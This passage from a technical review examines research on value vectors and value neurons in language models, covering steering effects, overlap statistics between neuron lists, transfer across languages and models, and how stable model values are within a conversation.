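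But other parts of the overlap have little to do with particular values. Han and colleagues subtracted each value's intrinsic vector from its prompted one and found that the ten differences point in similar directions, with an average cosine of 0.476. They attribute this to a general tendency to follow instructions. So neurons chosen from prompted vectors could overlap across all ten values because they help the model follow the prompt.

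Researchers could do a simple check for shared vocabulary by comparing the texts without the model. They would count the words in the answers for each value, subtract the counts for the neutral answers, and compare the results with Schwartz's circle in the same way. If word counts alone gave a correlation of 0.5, the directions inside the model would add little evidence of a value structure. A stronger test would use texts that each express only one value, with wording matched between neighbouring values.

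The explanations also predict different results when researchers edit the power neurons:

| Explanation | Benevolence and universalism | Choice between power and achievement |
|---|---|---|
| The model has learned the value circle | fall | favours power |
| The neurons respond to vocabulary that power and achievement share | change little | no clear preference |
| The edit makes the model more decisive | rise along with the other values | no clear preference |

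The last column requires questions that force a choice between power and achievement. Han and colleagues already test steered models on dilemmas in which different values conflict, and the same format would work for these two adjacent values. For example, Maria might have to choose between running a large department, where she would control the budget but nobody would admire her work, and a research post with prestigious prizes but no authority. The researcher would ask many such questions, with the options in both orders, before and after amplifying the power neurons. If the model chose the department more often after the edit, the neurons would be tied to power in particular. If its answers became equally favourable to both jobs, it would be more accurate to call them self-enhancement neurons.

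## Whether the same components appear under other prompts, languages and models

A researcher who finds "power neurons" with one set of prompts might find different ones with another. Editing either set could still make the model's answers favour power, because many combinations of neurons push the residual stream in the same direction. It is therefore worth checking separately whether a new search picks the same neurons, whether it recovers the same value vector, and whether the old edit still works with the new prompts.

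A stable vector doesn't guarantee a stable list of neurons. Suppose a researcher computes a value vector twice, from different prompts, and each time keeps the 3 percent of neurons whose output directions have the largest absolute cosines with it, as NeVA does. If output directions were random, the two lists would overlap roughly as follows (the arithmetic comes from no published study):

| Cosine between the two vectors | Share of each list that is also on the other |
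|---|---|
| 0 | 3% |
| 0.5 | 15% |
| 0.7 | 29% |
| 0.9 | 57% |
| 0.95 | 69% |

Two vectors with a cosine of 0.9 are very similar, yet more than 40% of the neurons on each list would be missing from the other. Most of the missing neurons would be close to the cut-off, where a small change in the vector can move a neuron on or off the list.

### With and without an instruction

Han and colleagues test whether each basic value's direction stays the same when the prompt changes. They compare the intrinsic vector, which comes from answers the model gave without instruction, with the prompted vector, which comes from answers it gave when told to prioritise the value. The cosine between the two vectors is positive in every layer. In Qwen2.5-7B, whose residual stream has 3,584 dimensions, two unrelated directions would usually have a cosine between −0.03 and 0.03.

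To find out what each vector contributes by itself, they remove its overlap with the other one. If *p* is the prompted vector and *v* the intrinsic one, the remainder of *p* is

*p*′ = *p* − ((*p* · *v*) / (*v* · *v*)) *v*

For example, if *p* = (4, −2) and *v* = (4, 2), then *p* · *v* = 12 and *v* · *v* = 20, so the remainder is (4, −2) − 0.6 × (4, 2) = (1.6, −3.2). It is perpendicular to *v* and 80 percent as long as *p*.

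In the experiments, this step removed 32 to 73 percent of the norm. The cosine between the two vectors was therefore between about 0.73 and 0.96 if "norm" means length, or between about 0.57 and 0.85 if it means squared length. The vectors are clearly related in both cases, but at the lower end, two lists of neurons chosen from them could share only about a fifth of their members.

Han and colleagues found many shared neurons, but this doesn't show how much such lists would overlap. They call a neuron shared if it writes close to the axis the two vectors have in common, not if it appears in two separate searches. At the cosines above, two vectors of equal length would both lie within 30 degrees of that axis, so a neuron that wrote exactly along either one would count as shared. The excess of shared neurons is therefore mostly another sign that the vectors are similar.

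Steering with the vectors and their remainders gave these average gains for the ten values in English:

| Vector added to Qwen2.5-7B | Questionnaire (1 to 6) | Free text (0 to 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | +1.86 | +1.03 |
| Prompted | +2.44 | +1.12 |
| Intrinsic, overlap removed | +0.23 | +0.57 |
| Prompted, overlap removed | +1.31 | +0.52 |

On the questionnaire, the intrinsic vector loses nearly all its effect when the overlap is removed, while the prompted vector keeps more than half. Han and colleagues conclude that the prompted vector contains extra information that helps it steer. But the difference disappears in free text, where both remainders keep about half of the original effect. Llama-3.1-8B is an exception. In its English free text, the intrinsic remainder had no effect (−0.06), while the prompted one kept about half (+0.22, compared with +0.45 for the full vector).

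Length may explain part of the prompted vector's advantage. Han and colleagues multiply each vector by a fixed strength without normalizing its length, so a longer vector changes the model's activations more. In Llama, doubling the strength from 2 to 4 lowered the prompted vector's gain on the English questionnaire from 1.73 to 1.02 points but raised its remainder's gain from 1.10 to 1.75. The remainder is shorter, so it probably needs a higher strength to work best. Comparing vectors of equal length would show how much their directions matter.

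### What instructions add to every value

If instructions affected each value in its own way, the ten differences between prompted and intrinsic vectors would be nearly unrelated, but their average cosine is 0.476. For ten vectors of length 1, this means that the squared length of their average is

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.476 ≈ 0.53

so roughly half of a typical difference, measured by squared length, lies along one common direction. Han and colleagues' own figure is 48 to 68 percent, depending on the value.

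They interpreted this direction as a general tendency to follow instructions, and tested that interpretation by adding the direction to the model under opposite prompts. This raised the achievement score under prompts such as "You value achievement" and lowered it under prompts such as "You do not value achievement". The result is good evidence for their interpretation, because a direction that simply promoted values should have raised the score in both cases.

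A comparison with persona vectors, which other researchers had computed from persona-style prompts, suggests the same thing. Power and altruism have little in common as motives, so their vectors should have a low cosine similarity. The intrinsic power vector's cosine with altruism is only 0.03, but the prompted power vector's is 0.23. Benevolence's cosine with altruism also rises, from 0.31 to 0.42. The prompted power vector may well be closer to the altruism vector because both came from a model obeying a prompt.

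The prompted remainder, the part of the prompted vector that the intrinsic one lacks, also seems to promote value words. When Han and colleagues used it to steer Qwen2.5-7B toward achievement, frequent words in the answers included "achieve", "excellence" and "goal". With the intrinsic remainder, they included "provide", "consider" and "term". Across the ten values, the prompted remainder also made the text more repetitive, with only 20 percent of two-word sequences distinct, against 40 percent for the intrinsic remainder. The promotion of value words could help explain the prompted remainder's better questionnaire results, since a model more likely to write "success" might also agree more readily with a portrait of someone for whom success is important.

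### What this means for searches that use role-play

Su and colleagues' prompts ask for role-play on both sides of the contrast, so a neuron that responds to instruction-following in general should fire about equally often on both and not be selected. Han and colleagues' result therefore doesn't mean that the neurons Su and colleagues found are just instruction-following neurons.

But a neuron that carries the portrait's description forward to the answer would remain. Such a neuron could be important whenever the prompt describes someone who loves tradition, but have no role when a user asks whether to skip a family ceremony. The neurons found by role-play are therefore good candidates for explaining how a model plays a character with certain values, but weaker ones for explaining the values it expresses by default.

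The searches by Jin and colleagues and by Yang and colleagues avoid role-play, and Han and colleagues classify the first as a study of intrinsic expression. In both searches, however, the model reads short texts written by GPT-4o instead of answering in its own words. A model can recognise that Maria's decision to keep her job expresses security without advising her to keep it. These searches therefore need a separate check, in which the researcher finds the vector from the model's unprompted answers to Maria and compares it with the vector from the GPT-4o texts.

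### Other languages

Han and colleagues also took the vectors and neurons they had found with English answers and tested them on official translations of Schwartz's questionnaire. This is a test of whether the same edit still works. The table shows the average gain in points over the ten values:

| Edit | English | Chinese | Spanish | French | Korean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, intrinsic vector | +1.86 | +1.37 | about +2.1 | +2.05 | +1.29 |
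| Qwen2.5-7B, prompted vector | +2.44 | +1.49 | +2.71 | +2.46 | +1.95 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, shared neurons | +1.28 | +0.91 | +1.85 | +1.65 | +1.50 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, shared neurons | +1.07 | +0.97 | +0.83 | +0.58 | +0.16 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, shared neurons | +0.34 | −0.31 | −0.36 | −0.30 | −1.59 |

In Qwen2.5-7B, both vectors worked in all five languages, and in Spanish and French they worked at least as well as in English. This is convincing evidence that the vectors do more than promote English value words. In Llama, the neurons had a clear effect in the European languages and Chinese but almost none in Korean.

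An edit tuned on English answers can be far too strong in another language, even if its direction is right. In Llama, adding the prompted vector at strength 2 raised the Chinese scores by 1.36 points, but adding it at strength 4 lowered them by 1.71. The English gain also shrank at strength 4 but stayed positive.

The Korean results for the small Qwen model look more like a measurement problem than a failure of transfer. The questionnaire scores fell by 1.38 to 1.61 points whether Han and colleagues added either vector at strength 2, added either remainder, or amplified any of the three classes of neurons. If the edit had caused the drop, a stronger edit should have made it larger, but doubling the strength of the prompted remainder changed the drop only from 1.38 to 1.42. In free text, the same vectors changed the Korean scores by no more than 0.2 points at strength 2. Perhaps the unedited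 model's Korean questionnaire score came from different conditions, or perhaps even a slight edit changes how this model fills in the Korean form.

Han and colleagues chose the neurons in English and then forced them to be more active, so their results don't show whether a search in Spanish or Korean would pick the same neurons. The Chinese and English stories in *Following the Whispers of Values* are better suited to that question. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, they yielded lists of about 9,200 and 6,900 neurons. Two random lists of those lengths would share about 138 neurons, so an overlap in the thousands would suggest that the model uses many of the same neurons for values in both languages.

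### Other models

Each model's training starts from random numbers, so neuron 500 in layer 14 of one model has no particular relation to neuron 500 in layer 14 of another. Researchers who test further models have to repeat the search in each one, which can show whether the method works again.

Han and colleagues computed new vectors for four more models and tested them on the questionnaire in the same five languages:

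| Model | Average gain, intrinsic vector | Average gain, prompted vector |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | +0.66 | +1.07 |
| Gemma-2-9B | +0.90 | +1.81 |
| Qwen3-14B | +1.12 | +1.20 |
| Qwen3-8B | +0.77 | +0.87 |

The prompted and intrinsic vectors both reportedly steer successfully in every language tested, but the prompted vector lowered the Korean scores by 0.96 points in Qwen3-8B. The prompted vector beat the intrinsic one in 15 of the 20 combinations of model and language. All five exceptions are in the two Qwen3 models, so the advantage of prompted vectors may depend on a model's training.

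Some models may gain less because their unedited scores are already near the top of the scale, not because their vectors are worse. A model that already rates benevolence at 5.5 out of 6 can gain only half a point. Han and colleagues found that the gain correlated with the unedited score at −0.66 for intrinsic vectors and −0.74 for prompted ones. They take this as confirmation of the ceiling, but some negative correlation would appear even without a ceiling, because the gain is the edited score minus the unedited score. For example, if chance made an unedited score half a point too high, the gain would come out half a point too low.

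The layers where steering worked best also suggest that small models behave differently. For every value and both kinds of vector, the best layer was between 11 and 14 in Llama-3.1-8B and between 8 and 15 in Qwen2.5-7B. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the best layers ranged from the first to the last, and for self-direction they were layer 3 for the intrinsic vector and layer 27 for the prompted one. Either this model has no consistent location for values, or the steering effects were too weak to identify one.

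### Other samples of text

When Abootorabi and colleagues recomputed their 20 value directions from fresh, paraphrased and single-label examples, they measured how well each new set matched Schwartz's circle. This is a weaker test than comparing each new direction with the old one. If every direction rotated in the same way, the angles between the values and the match with the circle would stay the same, but none of the old vectors would steer the model as before. The researchers did not report the cosine between the old and new directions for each value, which they could easily calculate because they have both sets of vectors. They could then compare it with the cosines between different values. If the old and new security directions had a cosine of 0.8, but security and conformity had one of 0.75, the method could barely tell the two values apart.

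### Choosing the neurons twice

The published results for value neurons generally rest on one list of neurons per value. Researchers could measure how much that list depends on the prompts with a split-half test, in which they divide the prompts in two, select neurons separately from each half, and count how many appear on both lists. The lists may not be stable, since Ma and colleagues' ranking of coherence heads changed greatly after a small change in the labels.

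For Su and colleagues' conservation neurons, each half should contain 40 of the 80 conservation portraits and 40 of the 80 opposite ones. If only the questions were divided, a neuron that responded to one striking portrait could appear on both lists, making the result look more stable than it is.

The 3-point threshold also needs replacing, because smaller samples produce larger random differences. Halving the 3,750 questions for a value to 1,875 raises the standard error for a neuron that fires half the time from 1.15 to 1.63 points (under the assumptions used earlier). The share of such neurons that pass by chance rises from 0.9 to 6.6 percent. It would be better to take the same number of neurons from each half, for instance the 50 in each layer with the largest differences.

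Suppose the two lists for one layer have 30 neurons in common. Two random lists of 50 from 14,336 neurons would share

50 × 50 / 14,336 ≈ 0.17

neurons on average, so 30 is far beyond chance. But beating chance is a low bar here. Lists that shared only 3 neurons would also beat it, by a factor of about 17, and 47 of the 50 neurons on each would fail to reappear.

The overlap can also be used to estimate how many neurons in the layer respond to conservation. Suppose about 10 neurons in each half reach the cut-off by chance when the researcher shuffles the portrait labels. Each real list then contains about 40 neurons that aren't there by chance. Thirty of those reappear in the other half, so each search finds about 75 percent of the neurons that respond to conservation, and the layer contains about 40 / 0.75 ≈ 53 of them. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in the same way, by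 marking a first catch and counting the marked fish in a second. The method assumes that every neuron is equally easy to find, but some will respond to conservation more strongly than others, so the true total is probably higher than 53.

A high overlap wouldn't prove that the neurons are tied to conservation, because GPT-4o wrote the portraits in both halves. If it made all the conservation characters sound calm, neurons for a calm tone would appear on both lists. The researcher could check for this by building one list from the portraits and the other from the model's graded answers to real users. These lists would probably overlap less, but the neurons on both would be better candidates.

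### Whether the same question gets the same answer

All these tests depend on the model having fairly stable values to locate. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, asked 106 language models 150,000 questions each, based on 625 scenarios. They converted the answers into scores for Schwartz's ten values and compared these with the scores of about 95,000 people from the World Values Survey. They conclude that individual answers "swing" but stay close to a stable centre.

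Their first evidence for the swings comes from asking GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 to predict the emoji that belongs with a tweet, five times per tweet, at a setting that allows little random variation. More than half of the tweets got inconsistent answers. This shows that the models can be inconsistent on subjective tasks, but choosing between two heart emojis isn't a good test of whether a model prioritises security.

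The evidence for a stable centre is more relevant. In 11 of 21 representative models, the value scores varied less than among the people of any country in the survey. However, the spread within a country comes from differences between people, while the spread for a model comes from the answers of one system. A person who answered the survey 100 times would also vary far less than a whole country. A claim that a model's values are stable should therefore rest on comparing its spread with that of one person's repeated answers.

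Models also differ greatly in how much their answers vary. On Zhang and colleagues' measure of spread, GPT-4.1-mini scores 0.065 and Claude Opus 4.6 scores 0.480. A neuron search needs more prompts for a model whose answers vary widely, because a small sample could easily overrepresent one side of their range.

### Whether values last through a conversation

A model's priorities may also change during a conversation. In *Model vs. User*, Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues (2026) tracked the values of three models through ten-turn conversations in which another language model played the user. Each of the ten scenarios set either universalism against power or self-direction against security.

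After each reply, they ran the whole conversation through the model again and applied a linear probe to the last token. The probe gives a score for each of Schwartz's ten values. They standardised the scores and subtracted one from the other, for example

*A* = universalism score − power score

so *A* is positive when the model leans toward universalism. Without any steering, all three models leaned on average toward universalism and self-direction. But the balance often shifted between the first and last turns:

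| Model | Universalism minus power | Self-direction minus security |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | +0.97 | −0.87 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.51 | +0.33 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | −0.01 | +0.50 |

Qwen leaned strongly toward self-direction in its first reply and much less by the end, although nobody had told the model or the simulated user to favour a value.

Steering didn't reliably prevent such changes. In one condition, a system prompt told Qwen to favour self-direction while the user pushed for security. The balance started at 2.10, fell to between 0.1 and 0.4 by the second turn, and stayed there. Judged on the first reply alone, the prompt would have looked very effective. When the model and the user had opposite instructions, the side that matched the model's original leaning won on average in 39 of 48 cases, whether the model or the user argued for it.

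Adding a value vector to the residual stream often kept the balance of values more stable than a system prompt did, but it could also make the text incoherent. On a 0 to 100 coherence scale, Qwen scored about 87 when steered toward self-direction but only 21 to 25 when steered toward security, where it began repeating itself. This repetition may explain some of the apparent stability, since a model that writes the same sentences every turn gets nearly the same probe score each time.

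The probe's scores for conversations may be inaccurate. Liscio and colleagues trained it on separate short texts, not conversations, and didn't check its scores for the conversations against human judgments. Given a random text that expresses a value and a random text that doesn't, the probe scores the first higher 82 to 84 percent of the time. A falling score could also reflect a change of subject. A user might first ask whether to take a job abroad and, a few turns later, how to rent out her flat. The second answer would contain less about freedom or security even if the model's priorities were the same.

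A researcher could separate these explanations by asking the same value question at the first and tenth turns, with different conversations in between. If the advice changed, the model's priorities would have shifted along with the probe's reading. Searches for value neurons have used single replies or short texts, so the neurons they found may not matter equally later in a conversation. To test this with the same design, the researcher could select one list of neurons from first-turn answers and another from tenth-turn answers, then compare their overlap with the overlap between two lists selected from first-turn answers alone.
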